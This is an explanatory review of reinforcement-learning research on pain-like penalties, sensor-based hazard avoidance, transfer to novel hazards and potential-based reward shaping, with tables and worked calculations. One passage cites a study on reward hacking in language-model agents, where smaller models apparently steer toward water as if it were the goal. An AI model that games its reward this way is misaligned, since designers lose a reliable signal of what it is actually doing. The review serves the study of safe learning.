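A penalty that jumps from 0 to 61% of its maximum at the edge of the danger zone might be unusually hard to learn from. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter therefore repeated the experiment with three other shapes. A binary signal came on only at the mechanical limit, a linear one rose steadily across the danger zone, and the third was what they called a smooth exponential. They called the original curve the abrupt exponential. They retuned the settings for each shape.

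| Signal | Penalty: final error | Penalty: error summed over training | Input: final error | Input: error summed over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward alone) | 39 mm | baseline | 39 mm | baseline |
| Binary | 36 mm | 22% higher | 48 mm | 27% higher |
| Linear | 33 mm | 16% higher | 33 mm | 5% higher |
| Abrupt exponential | 36 mm | 44% higher | 27 mm | 1% lower |
| Smooth exponential | 24 mm | 71% higher | 32 mm | 5% lower |

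The penalty slowed learning whatever its shape, so the jump in the original curve didn't cause the slowdown. But the slowest learner ended up the most accurate. The smooth penalty also finished with less than half the exposure of the smooth input (p < 0.001). A designer who trains in simulation and cares only about the finished robot might accept slower learning for these gains, but one who trains on real hardware probably wouldn't.

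This result needs some caution because Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after training between any of these conditions and the reward alone. The shape of the smooth penalty is also unclear. They describe it as avoiding the jump at the edge of the danger zone, but their printed formula would make it jump to 95% of its maximum there, almost like a plain threshold. Exposure is also hard to compare between rows because they define it using all four signal shapes, and the same posture may count for more under one shape than another.

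Using the signal as both an input and a penalty gave no consistent benefit. Adding the input made up for part of the penalty's slowness with the abrupt exponential, but more than doubled the final error with the smooth one.

### A penalty that did speed up reaching

Tamosiunaite, Wörgötter and Asfour (2008), in *Implementation of nSARSA with function approximation in its two stages*, found that a joint-limit penalty made a simulated arm learn faster. The arm moved in three dimensions and had two joints with two angles each. The penalty rose linearly over the last 5% of each angle's range. They tested maximum penalties from 1 to 100 and a control with no penalty, repeating each condition 50 times. In each repeat, the arm practiced for 20 trials, and they then recorded the length and success of the next 100.

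The penalty shortened the arm's paths, raised its success rate and made the results much more consistent across repeats. Maximum penalties between 35 and 75 worked best. With a maximum of 35, the arm needed an average of 13 or 14 steps and succeeded in about 90% of trials.

The base reward probably accounts for much of the penalty's benefit. Besides a reward of 1 for touching the target, the arm earned something for every step that brought it closer. The experimenters had placed the target so that this shaping reward repeatedly drew the arm into its joint limits, and the penalty counteracted that pull. A purely sparse reward would not draw the arm into its limits this way, so the penalty would have had less to correct.

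Tamosiunaite and colleagues tried rewarding the arm only for touching the target. Its paths were about ten times as long and it reached the target in only about half the trials, so they dropped that reward without combining it with the penalty, although that combination was the most relevant to sparse rewards. They also erased everything the arm had learned during each failed trial. This removed one of the main advantages of a penalty, because the arm could not learn from the penalties it received in those trials.

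The two arm experiments differ in nearly every respect that might matter:

| | Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues | Tamosiunaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 for reaching the target | 1 for touching the target, plus a reward for each step closer |
| Largest penalty per step | 0.1 | 1 to 100, with 35 to 75 working best |
| Targets | 1,000 in each training pass | One at a time |
| Direct effect of a penalty | Lowers the value of the posture | Lowers the value of the movement |
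| Effect on learning | Slower | Faster |

The results in the row on direct effects reflect how the algorithms work. The arm that learned faster kept separate values for increasing and decreasing each angle, and it moved each angle in the direction with the higher value. A penalty for pushing an angle upward against its limit lowered the value of increasing it, so the arm turned back at once. In CACLA, a bad outcome does not change the arm's movement as directly.

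With one target, the arm can usually find a path that avoids its joint limits, but with 1,000 targets it often can't. The NAO elbow bends in one direction, so only one posture reaches each point in the plane. If the targets came from evenly spread joint angles, both joints would be outside their danger zones for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them, and the other 36% would require the arm to enter a zone. For those targets, the penalty discouraged the posture that earned the reward.

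Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the earlier success was a "lucky" case, since Tamosiunaite and colleagues tuned nothing systematically and trained on a single pair of start and target at a time. The single pair is a fair concern, but luck does not convincingly explain an improvement that held over 50 repeats and a wide range of penalty sizes. Tamosiunaite and colleagues also got similar results when they moved the target and when they swapped it with the starting point. Each finding is probably right for the particular arm, reward and algorithm that produced it.

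Penalties can help with either dense or sparse rewards. Hao's arm, which had a dense reward, learned to avoid the pillars sooner with a graded penalty, and intrinsic fear sped up learning in Freeway, where the reward is sparse. Adding a distance reward to the NAO arm, or removing it from Hao's, would show how much the base reward matters, but neither team did this.

### Keeping punishment out of the reward

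If adding punishment to the reward causes problems, one remedy is to learn about the two separately. Balkenius and Winberg (2008) did this for an agent navigating mazes in *Fast Learning in an Actor-Critic Architecture with Reward and Punishment*. Alongside the usual actor and critic, a third module learned which actions led to punishment and suppressed them. The agent learned faster than standard actor-critic and Q-learning agents on every maze tested.

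According to Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, each module received different information. The critic received the agent's position in the maze, which let it learn values that increased toward the goal. The actor received only the locations of nearby obstacles. The punishment module also received these locations, but it treated each arrangement of obstacles as a separate case. After bumping into a wall on its left, the agent could then rule out turning left wherever the nearby obstacles were arranged the same way, without avoiding left turns in general.

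This design addresses both problems that the NAO arm may have had, because it keeps punishment separate from reward and lets a bad outcome change the agent's choices directly. But Balkenius and Winberg also changed the agent's inputs. Choosing actions based on nearby obstacles could by itself speed up maze learning, because what the agent learns in one corridor then applies in every similar corridor. Isolating the benefit of the separate module would require a control agent with the same inputs whose punishments were included in the ordinary reward.

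### Learning from impacts and burns

Some robot projects describe a pain signal and report successful learning, but didn't test the same system without the signal. Their results can show that such a system works, and sometimes where it fails, but not that the signal made learning faster or safer.

In *Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Richardson (2018) wanted a robot to generate its own penalties without anyone having to program a collision detector for each task. A neural network learned to predict the simulated robot's next state from its current one, and a large prediction error indicated that something had struck the robot. With the error threshold set high enough to rule out false alarms, the detector missed 10 collisions in 150 simulations.

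The robot's task was to dodge balls. For a single ball, Richardson used the detector to label 2,800 videos and trained a second network to predict collisions from the camera image. This network classified 91% of frames correctly and usually predicted a hit within about the first tenth of a second, while the ball took about two seconds to arrive. A simple hand-written rule solved the task by moving the robot left or right whenever a hit seemed likely.

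With eight balls, Richardson trained the robot by reinforcement learning, using the detector's output as the reward. The robot received a penalty proportional to the prediction error when a ball hit it, and a reward of 1 for every step of a run without any hits. No policy solved the task, but the best ones took fewer hits than five of six simple strategies, such as always driving left at full speed or choosing at random, and roughly matched the sixth.

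The penalty can't fairly be blamed for the failure, since eight balls are much harder to dodge than one, and Richardson suspected that the task might not be reasonably solvable as designed. The slow simulator also left little room for tuning. Still, the penalty came from the impact detector rather than the network that anticipated impacts, so it arrived too late for the robot to dodge. Penalizing the predicted danger would have given the robot some lead time, much as intrinsic fear does.

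A penalty can't give a physical robot the protection it needs while it is still learning. Junge, Qiu and Hughes therefore paired learning with a reflex in *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*. Their robot arm cleared blocks from a mock stove, where a red light showed which hotplates were on. When a heat sensor on the gripper passed a set temperature, an analog circuit overrode the controller and drove the 12-volt motor at 30 volts to release the block. This was about twice as fast as releasing it through the controller, although the experimenters acknowledge that a faster controller could react as quickly.

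The same signal trained the robot to recognize hot blocks by sight. Whenever the robot touched one, the program labeled it as hot in the camera image and retrained an image-recognition network. Picking up a cold block scored 1 and picking up a hot one scored −2. If the network gives a probability *p* that a block is hot, the expected score for picking it up is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−2) = 1 − 3*p*

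so the robot should leave any block with more than a one-in-three chance of being hot. At first it assumed that every block was cold and had to burn itself to find out otherwise. Over 30 arrangements of the stove, it learned quickly, and it judged 14 of the last 15 perfectly.

Here the sensor mainly supplied training labels, and the penalty entered only as a fixed number in the decision rule. This design is sensible because the network learned what a hot block looks like from relatively few burns, and the designer could change the −2 penalty without retraining it. However, Junge and colleagues did not measure how many burns the reflex or the learning method prevented compared with any alternative. The setting also posed little danger, since a block counted as hot above 30 °C, which does not harm a gripper.

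### A penalty with no hazard

A negative signal can speed up learning even when there is nothing to avoid. *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) placed an agent in a 7 × 7 grid where nothing could harm it. One food cell gave a reward of 1 for each step the agent spent there, and every other cell gave 0. In one version the food stayed in place for the agent's 2,500-step life, and in the other it moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life.

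The agents learned from a "well-being" score, from which the program subtracted a weighted "pain-belief". This belief came from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that used a series of noisy observations to infer whether the agent was in pain. An observation counted as noxious when the rest of the agent's score fell below zero. Petrowski and Gašić compared a model of normal pain with one of chronic pain, using values from earlier research on pain perception.

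They searched a large range of settings for the best agents of each type and tested each in 300 grids. With food as the only other part of the score, the average numbers of steps spent on food were:

| Pain model | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Normal | 2,280 | 3,102 |
| Chronic | 2,266 | 4,143 |

These improvements are large, but the model's arithmetic suggests that they have little to do with inferring pain. In the chronic version, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so observations carry no information and the agent's belief that it is in pain stays at about 0.78. The best chronic agent for moving food had a weight of 0.9 on pain, which gives a constant penalty of 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.7 per step, and a weight of 0.7 on food. Each step on food therefore scored 0, and every other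 step scored −0.7. The normal model's belief is also nearly constant in this setting, soon settling at about 0.05, because a score made up only of food never falls below zero and every observation is harmless.

A constant penalty helps an agent explore. The agent's estimates of how good each action is commonly start at zero, so without a penalty, a step that finds no food teaches it nothing and gives it no reason to try something else. With a penalty, the estimate for each unsuccessful action drops below zero, so the agent favors untried actions and searches fairly systematically. The best agents without pain compensated by acting at random on 10% of steps, compared with 1% for the agents with pain, and this randomness kept reducing their reward after they had found the food.

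The penalty helps even more when the food moves. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the estimated value of being on the food cell can reach 100 times the reward for one step's food. Once the food has gone, an agent with a learning rate of 0.9 that stays there lowers this estimate by only 0.9% per step. The chronic agent's estimate for the food cell was zero, so it had no inflated value to unlearn.

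Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic signal is close to a constant deduction, and their other results support this. Some of their agents already compared each outcome with a fixed aspiration level, which has much the same effect as a step cost. Adding pain to those agents changed the best result by less than 1% in seven of eight comparisons, and two of those seven changes were for the worse. In the eighth comparison, it raised the best result by about 5%.

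In experiments with real hazards, a sensor penalty also makes the reward negative on many unsuccessful steps, which may lead the agent to search more widely. An agent that learns faster with the penalty may have learned where the danger is, or it may only have searched more widely. Intrinsic fear's success in Freeway may be partly due to this wider search. One way to separate the two effects is to add a control agent that receives the same average penalty at moments unrelated to the hazard.

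## Does learned avoidance carry over to dangers the agent has never met?

An agent can learn exactly where the danger is in training and still walk into one somewhere else. Whether its avoidance carries over depends on how the new danger differs from the old one and whether the policy can detect the difference.

### Three kinds of novel hazard

A novel hazard is a danger whose position or kind was absent from the agent's training. The mildest case is a known hazard in a new place, as when someone moves the hot vent to the other corridor. The thermometer detects the vent as well as before, so a robot that has learned to turn back from heat can still avoid it, but one that has only learned to stay away from the vent's old position can't.

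A new hazard may also have a familiar sensor signature. A robot that trained around steam vents might meet a fire, which also raises its thermometer reading. It will turn back, though perhaps too late, because a reading that indicated a safe distance from steam might occur one step from a spreading fire. Rehberg and Alexis's quadrotor trained among simple shapes and then flew through a forest. It could handle the new obstacles because a nearby tree and a nearby box both produce a short distance reading. For the same reason, a robot that learned to avoid heat will also turn back from harmless sources, such as a sunlit floor.

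The worst case is a new hazard that the sensor can't read. A thermometer doesn't register a stairwell, so an agent learns nothing about stairs from a heat penalty, whatever the penalty's weight. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a similar artificial world, LavaGrid, where the lava is hidden from the agent and has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible layouts. Lava on one tile might stand for a dog running in front of a car and lava on the next tile for a patch of ice, so the agent learns nothing about one by stepping into the other. It can only remember its mistakes and avoid repeating them.

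Sometimes the hazard stays the same but the sensor changes. One example in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shifts an agent's view of the surrounding grid by one cell in each direction. A policy that used its sensor readings correctly in training will then avoid the wrong cells.

### What the policy has to detect

Once training ends, a policy is a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. If two situations produce the same observation, the policy treats them alike. The penalty helped shape the rule, but it no longer affects what the agent does.

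Suppose the vent robot observes only its own position, and a penalty weight of 0.5 has taught it to take the long route. If someone then moves the vent beside the second step of that route, the robot will still follow it, and its task return will fall to 0.9 × 0.95⁷ = 0.628. The short route, which is now safe, would return 0.95³ = 0.857. Hao's arm, which learned to avoid pillars it couldn't observe, would presumably have similar trouble if someone moved the pillars far enough.

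Giving the policy the heat reading as an input, or a correlated signal such as a camera image of steam, would let the robot respond to the change, provided the signal comes early enough for it to turn back. The designer also has to move the vent during training so that the robot needs the signal to predict the penalty. If the vent always stood in the same place, a policy that relied only on position would earn just as much reward.

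The robot could instead go on learning after deployment, which requires keeping both the sensor and the penalty. Suppose it has one estimate for each route and, after each trip, moves that route's estimate halfway toward the trip's penalized return. It starts with 0.48 for the long route and 0.30 for the short one. If the rest of the long route is now cool, a trip the robot survives returns 0.698 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.223. Two such trips lower the estimate to 0.35 and then 0.29, and the robot switches to the short route, but by then it has run a 19% risk of destruction.

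### Familiar hazards in new places

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of whether an agent can cope when a hazard moves. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on one map, and in the test map the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues chose a single training map because the test map would not be unusual for an agent that had trained on many variants.

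The agent's observation listed the contents of every cell, including the lava. But a memorized series of moves worked perfectly on the training map, so the agent didn't need to use that information. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for a million steps on this and seven other safety problems, and reported that neither solved the set satisfactorily.

They suggested two ways to cross safely. The agent can sense the lava as it goes and steer around it, or it can choose the path that stays farthest from the lava in the training map, which also protects it from changes it fails to sense in time. A graded sensor penalty encourages such wide margins. With this penalty, Hao's arm kept nearly 5 cm from the pillars on average, so it could probably tolerate a pillar that had moved two or three centimeters, even without detecting the move.

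Newer agents have done better on the lava problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models scored very badly on it before training, but that training raised their validation scores almost in step with their training scores. On an island map from the same set, the smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal because entering either ends the episode.

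A more ambitious idea is to learn avoidance once and reuse it in other tasks. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, trained a separate "instinct" network to override a policy near hazards. The instinct sees the situation and the policy's proposed action, and outputs an action of its own along with a number *m* between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out

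*m* × (policy's action) + (1 − *m*) × (instinct's action)

If the policy outputs a forward movement of 0.1, the instinct outputs a backward movement of 0.1, and *m* is 0.2, the agent moves back at 0.06.

Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct to keep it out of them. The instinct's reward at each step was

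(1 − 100*h*) × *m* × (progress toward the goal) × 15

where *h* is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. With *m* = 1, progress of 0.01 earns 0.15 on safe ground and costs 14.85 in a hazard zone. The factor *m* discourages the instinct from interfering when there is no need. The formula has a flaw, since moving away from the goal inside a hazard zone multiplies two negative numbers and so earns a large reward. This may have done little harm because the frozen policy usually headed for the goal.

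The instinct then protected new, untrained policies as they learned two other tasks, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a target. On the button task, the median training run had 608 hazard collisions in about 64,500 episodes, fewer than one per hundred episodes. The final agents moved more cautiously than agents without an instinct and scored slightly lower on the button task, but about the same on the box task.

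One comparison agent was an ordinary policy trained first on the goal task with hazards and then on the new tasks with a hazard penalty in its reward. It collided much less than a policy starting from scratch, so some of its avoidance carried over. But it collided far more than the agent with the instinct. A learning agent has to try random actions, and the ordinary policy had no mechanism to block the dangerous ones. Further training could also overwrite the avoidance it had learned, whereas the instinct's weights stayed fixed.

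These counts exclude collisions during the instinct's own training, which Grbic and Risi assume would take place somewhere harmless, such as a simulator. They also assume hazards look the same in every task. The agent had 16 range readings dedicated to hazard zones, and these worked identically in all three tasks. The experiment therefore tested known hazards in new places, and the instinct could not have detected a hazard that those readings missed.

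### Learning a new map from its costs

An agent without a hazard sensor can still adapt to a new map if it receives a signal when it is harmed. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this without changing its weights after deployment. The network chooses each action using a record of its earlier steps in the new map, including their rewards and costs. During training, the objective subtracted a penalty whenever an episode's expected cost exceeded a set budget.

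In the simplest test, the agent moved around a 9 × 9 grid with about 25 obstacles and received a penalty of 1 for stepping on one. It could observe its own position but not the obstacles or the goal. During training, a cell's chance of holding an obstacle was proportional to e^(−α*d*), where *d* is its distance from the center. The test maps used e^(α*d*), which put most obstacles near the edge. With α = 0.5, for example, a cell next to the center would be about ten times as likely as a corner cell to hold an obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in the test.

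The test obstacles and goals mostly lie farther out than those in training, so it is hard for the agent to succeed by blending remembered routes. Its returns still rose and its costs fell from one episode to the next. The same happened in simulations of a rolling robot and a car, with range sensing removed. Moeini and colleagues also tested two methods that adapt by updating their weights, and neither learned to avoid the obstacles reliably. When they gave their own agent a smaller cost budget, it behaved more cautiously and nearly always stayed within it.

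However, this agent learns where the obstacles are by hitting them. Its ability to learn quickly from costs carries over from training, which is useful when a collision scrapes a bumper but much less so when it destroys the robot. The agent also needs the cost signal for as long as it is in use. If its designers removed the collision detector after training, its record would contain no costs to learn from.

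### Does avoidance last when the constraint is gone?

Some designers instead want safeguards during training that they can later remove. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, tested this with a simulated point that had to reach goals on a flat square without crossing a circular danger zone of radius 0.4. Their method, GCSL-NF, trains a network to estimate the probability that each action will lead to the goal. The network learns from failures to reach the original goal, and also from successes, including accidental ones, by treating wherever the agent ended up as though that had been its goal.

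To teach the agent about the danger zone, the experimenters set the target probability to zero for any action that would enter it. In some versions they also blocked such actions during training or replaced them with safe ones. They then switched off every safeguard and recorded 5,000 test trips for each method and setting. Almost all the GCSL-NF versions reached their goals accurately and stayed out of the zone's most dangerous inner part.

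Agents that learned about the danger zone through a reward penalty did worse. Some reached their goals but entered the zone, while others avoided its inner part only because they stayed far from their goals. This is limited evidence against penalties, because these agents used different learning algorithms as well as a different safety signal.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an agent can keep avoiding the danger zone after the training safeguards are removed, even on trips between new starting points and goals. But the zone was in the same place in training and testing, and the agent could observe its own position, so it could memorize the zone's location without learning to detect the danger. An agent that had done this could not tell if the zone moved.

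### Why safe behavior transfers worse than skill

A change of task can disrupt avoidance even when the hazards stay put. For example, a drone may have a pillar directly ahead and a target behind the pillar, slightly to the left. If the target moves slightly to the right, a drone that ignores the pillar has to turn only a few degrees, but one that avoids it may have to switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. A network trained on only a few tasks will have difficulty predicting when a small change in the task requires such a large change in the safe behavior.

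Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, proved a version of this for a simple class of control problems. The state at each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

where uₜ is the agent's action, wₜ is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets how much each kind of deviation from zero costs, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. The ordinary controller K_unsafe(Q) is the best one for task Q when the agent disregards worst-case disturbances. The safe controller K_safe(Q) does best under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

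They compared the two by their Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it, so a high value here means that a slightly different task can require a very different controller. Under certain conditions on the matrices,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ *a*³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extremes of A, B and R line up.

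If *a*, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.01, the safe controller is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is more sensitive. A small ‖A‖ describes a system that settles almost immediately without control. The ordinary controller then has little to do in any task, so its sensitivity is close to zero, which accounts for much of the high ratio. The theorem is weakest for systems that need a lot of control. In simulations, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

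Slutzky and colleagues also trained networks to imitate teachers that took safety into account or ignored it. The table gives the average difference between each network's output and its teacher's. These errors are comparable within a setting but not between settings.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
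| Linear system | Withstands disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Language model using customer-records software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model using customer-records software | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

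The row on banned regions is the most relevant to hazard avoidance. These regions stayed in the same places throughout, and only the destination changed in new tasks. Even so, the network's error on new tasks was nearly six times as large with the safe teacher as with the one that ignored safety. Errors on the training tasks were small with both teachers, so a designer who checked only those tasks would have missed the problem.

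The experiments measured imitation error, though, not how often the quadcopter entered a banned region. They also involved no reward penalty or trial-and-error learning, so they are only indirect evidence about sensor penalties. The quadcopter observed its position, tilt and speed but had no sensor for the banned regions, so it had to learn where they were from its teacher's flights. A range finder might make the problem easier, because "turn away from what is close" is a good rule for almost any destination. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution, and a hazard reading might be one.

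### Learning about danger from examples

A designer who knows what a danger looks like can show the agent examples before the agent meets it. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. They made each of the 38 danger examples by starting the agent somewhere safe and moving it toward the fatal area within three actions. For the 38 safe examples, they placed the agent at random and had it take three actions in any other direction.

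The fear threshold sets how closely something must resemble a danger example to trigger the penalty, so the agent generalizes more widely from these examples when the threshold is low. The averages below come from five runs of 1,000 episodes per condition, with the spread given after the ± sign.

| Fear signal | Steps survived, out of 150 | Spread | Total fear penalty | Best task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
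| None | 115 | 8 | 0 | Goal never reached |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 9 | 6.2 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 11 | 3.6 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 7 | 9.5 | 0.082 |
| Single images, no threshold | 61 | 19 | 29.6 | 0.028 |

The middle threshold produced slightly longer episodes than the lowest, although Sanchez and colleagues expected the lowest to produce the longest and at one point write that it did. The difference is too small to mean much with five runs. The highest threshold should penalize the fewest kinds of movement, yet its agents accumulated more penalty than those at the other two, probably because they went near the danger more often. They also survived no longer than agents without a fear signal, so a signal that responded only to near-copies of the examples gave no useful protection.

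Survival time is an imperfect measure because reaching the goal also ends the episode. Sanchez and colleagues partly attribute the middle threshold's longer episodes to its agents finding the goal less often. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses a clearer measure on unfamiliar 5 × 5 lava maps. It separately counts the maps an agent solves and the maps where it enters lava, and treats running out of time as an acceptable failure. By that measure, the agents with the two lower thresholds would probably die less often than those without fear but solve almost no maps, since their average task reward stayed near zero.

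The examples came from the same simulated street that the agents later walked, so the fear model had already been trained on dangers that the agents had not yet met. The results show that a few dozen examples can replace some of the fatal accidents an agent would otherwise learn from, but not how the fear model would respond to a different street or to a danger unlike any of the examples. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that the agent and the fear model process images separately, so the agent may learn to avoid the wrong features of a scene.

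### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

No set of examples covers everything, so a designer may prefer an agent that is wary of whatever its training left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function only as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but never thinks of lava because the training map has none. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight through lava when it meets some.

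Their robot instead considers many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights *w*, one for each kind of terrain, and its probability given the designer's reward is

P(*w* | designer's reward) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability before seeing the designer's reward, and β reflects how competent the robot assumes the designer is. The vector φ counts how much of each terrain the robot would cross in the training map if it followed the designer's reward, and Z(*w*) is a normalizing term. Since the training map has no lava, the count for lava is zero, and the lava weight drops out of *w*·φ. The robot learns a good deal about grass, but as far as it knows, lava could still be harmless, valuable or deadly.

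It then plans for the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible. Suppose three equally likely reward functions give lava a value of +0.5, 0 and −0.8, and a detour lowers the reward by 0.3. The average value of lava is −0.1, which is better than −0.3, so a robot that used the average would drive through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −0.8 with −0.3 and takes the detour.

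The same reasoning can help when a sensor misreads a hazard. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The designer's reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have fitted the training map equally well, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized. A second sensor can reveal a hazard that the first one misses, as long as their readings of it differ.

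In the hardest version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 numerical features for each cell and no label for lava. The robot still avoided lava well when the designer's reward depended directly on those features. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes called it a target, which misled a robot that took the reward literally. The cautious robot also did worse, because classification made the designer's reward a more complicated function of the features and so made it harder to infer which rewards were plausible. A penalty based on a classifier's output could fail in the same way, because the classifier may give something new a familiar and harmless label.

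A serious drawback of the method is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold if it has never seen one. The robot must also solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this only in small grid worlds.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) take wariness of novelty further in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. It learns from experience that familiar situations bring good rewards, so it has little to gain from trying a new one where it can't rule out the loss. It hands control to a mentor, such as a trusted human operator, whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below.

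The size of L determines how easily this happens. If the agent gives probability *p* to suffering −L at every step from now on, its expected value (averaged over future steps) is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)*p*

which is −1 or lower once *p* reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. With L = 999, 0.2% is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest computer program that can read through the agent's history and stop at exactly that point. A shorter program means a more novel moment. "Stop the first time the temperature passes 80 °C" is a short program, so the agent treats that moment as highly novel. The larger the parameter L, the more readily the agent calls on its mentors. They prove that if the shortest program for recognizing an event is K bits long, and L is at least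 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor has. Each extra bit in K doubles the L required.

They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. The agent learns from mentors by handing over control at random. At step *t*, it starts a period of mentor control with probability *t*^(−1/3), lasting ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under mentor control shrinks slowly toward zero. With γ = 0.95, a mentor would still be in control about a third of the time after a million steps.

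This is a mathematical result about an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The protection also depends on mentors who know how to act safely in unfamiliar situations. Because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, it can't achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors have never achieved.

Even this agent would have trouble with a hazard that its sensors can't detect. The guarantee covers events that a program could recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, and an odorless gas might leave no trace in that record. The agent might still stop at the door of the gas-filled room because it had never entered that room, but it would do the same at every other new room.

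## Can a penalty guide learning without changing the best policy?

An ordinary heat penalty with *w* = 0.5 makes the vent robot take the long route, although the task reward favors the short one. A designer who only wants to speed up learning needs an added reward that doesn't change which route is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that such a reward exists. Applied to a hazard, it subtracts reward when the agent moves toward danger and adds it back when the agent moves away.

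### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. For a hazard, Φ would be low near the danger and higher elsewhere. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. The theorem holds for any bounded Φ, however badly chosen. Every policy that is best with F added is also best without it, and vice versa.

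To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄:

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

The potentials of s₂ and s₃ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, which is called telescoping. After *n* steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(s₁). If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, and if it does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₁), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

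The value of taking action *a* in state *s* changes in an equally simple way:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In a state with a potential of −0.5, shaping raises the values of two actions from 0.8 and 0.6 to 1.3 and 1.1, so the better action is still better by 0.2. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, that this identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best still falls 0.01 short after shaping.

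Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore rely only on potential-based rewards, though multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Other penalties may do no damage in a particular task. For example, an ordinary heat penalty with *w* = 0.1 lowers the vent robot's short route to 0.677 and its long route to 0.655, so the short route remains the best. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), the converse rests on an assumption about the task's transitions that later work weakened. The notes trace the main result to Porteus, who published a similar one in 1975.

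### Charging and refunding the vent robot

Suppose the designer sets Φ = −*k* × heat, with *k* = 0.5. On the short route, a robot that survives entering the hot cell receives 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475 on that step. On the next step it leaves the cell and receives 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. Because this reward comes one step later, discounting reduces it to 0.475, which exactly cancels the penalty. If the heat destroys the robot on entry, there is no penalty, because the wreck is a final state with a potential of zero.

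| Added reward | Short route | Long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.698 | Short |
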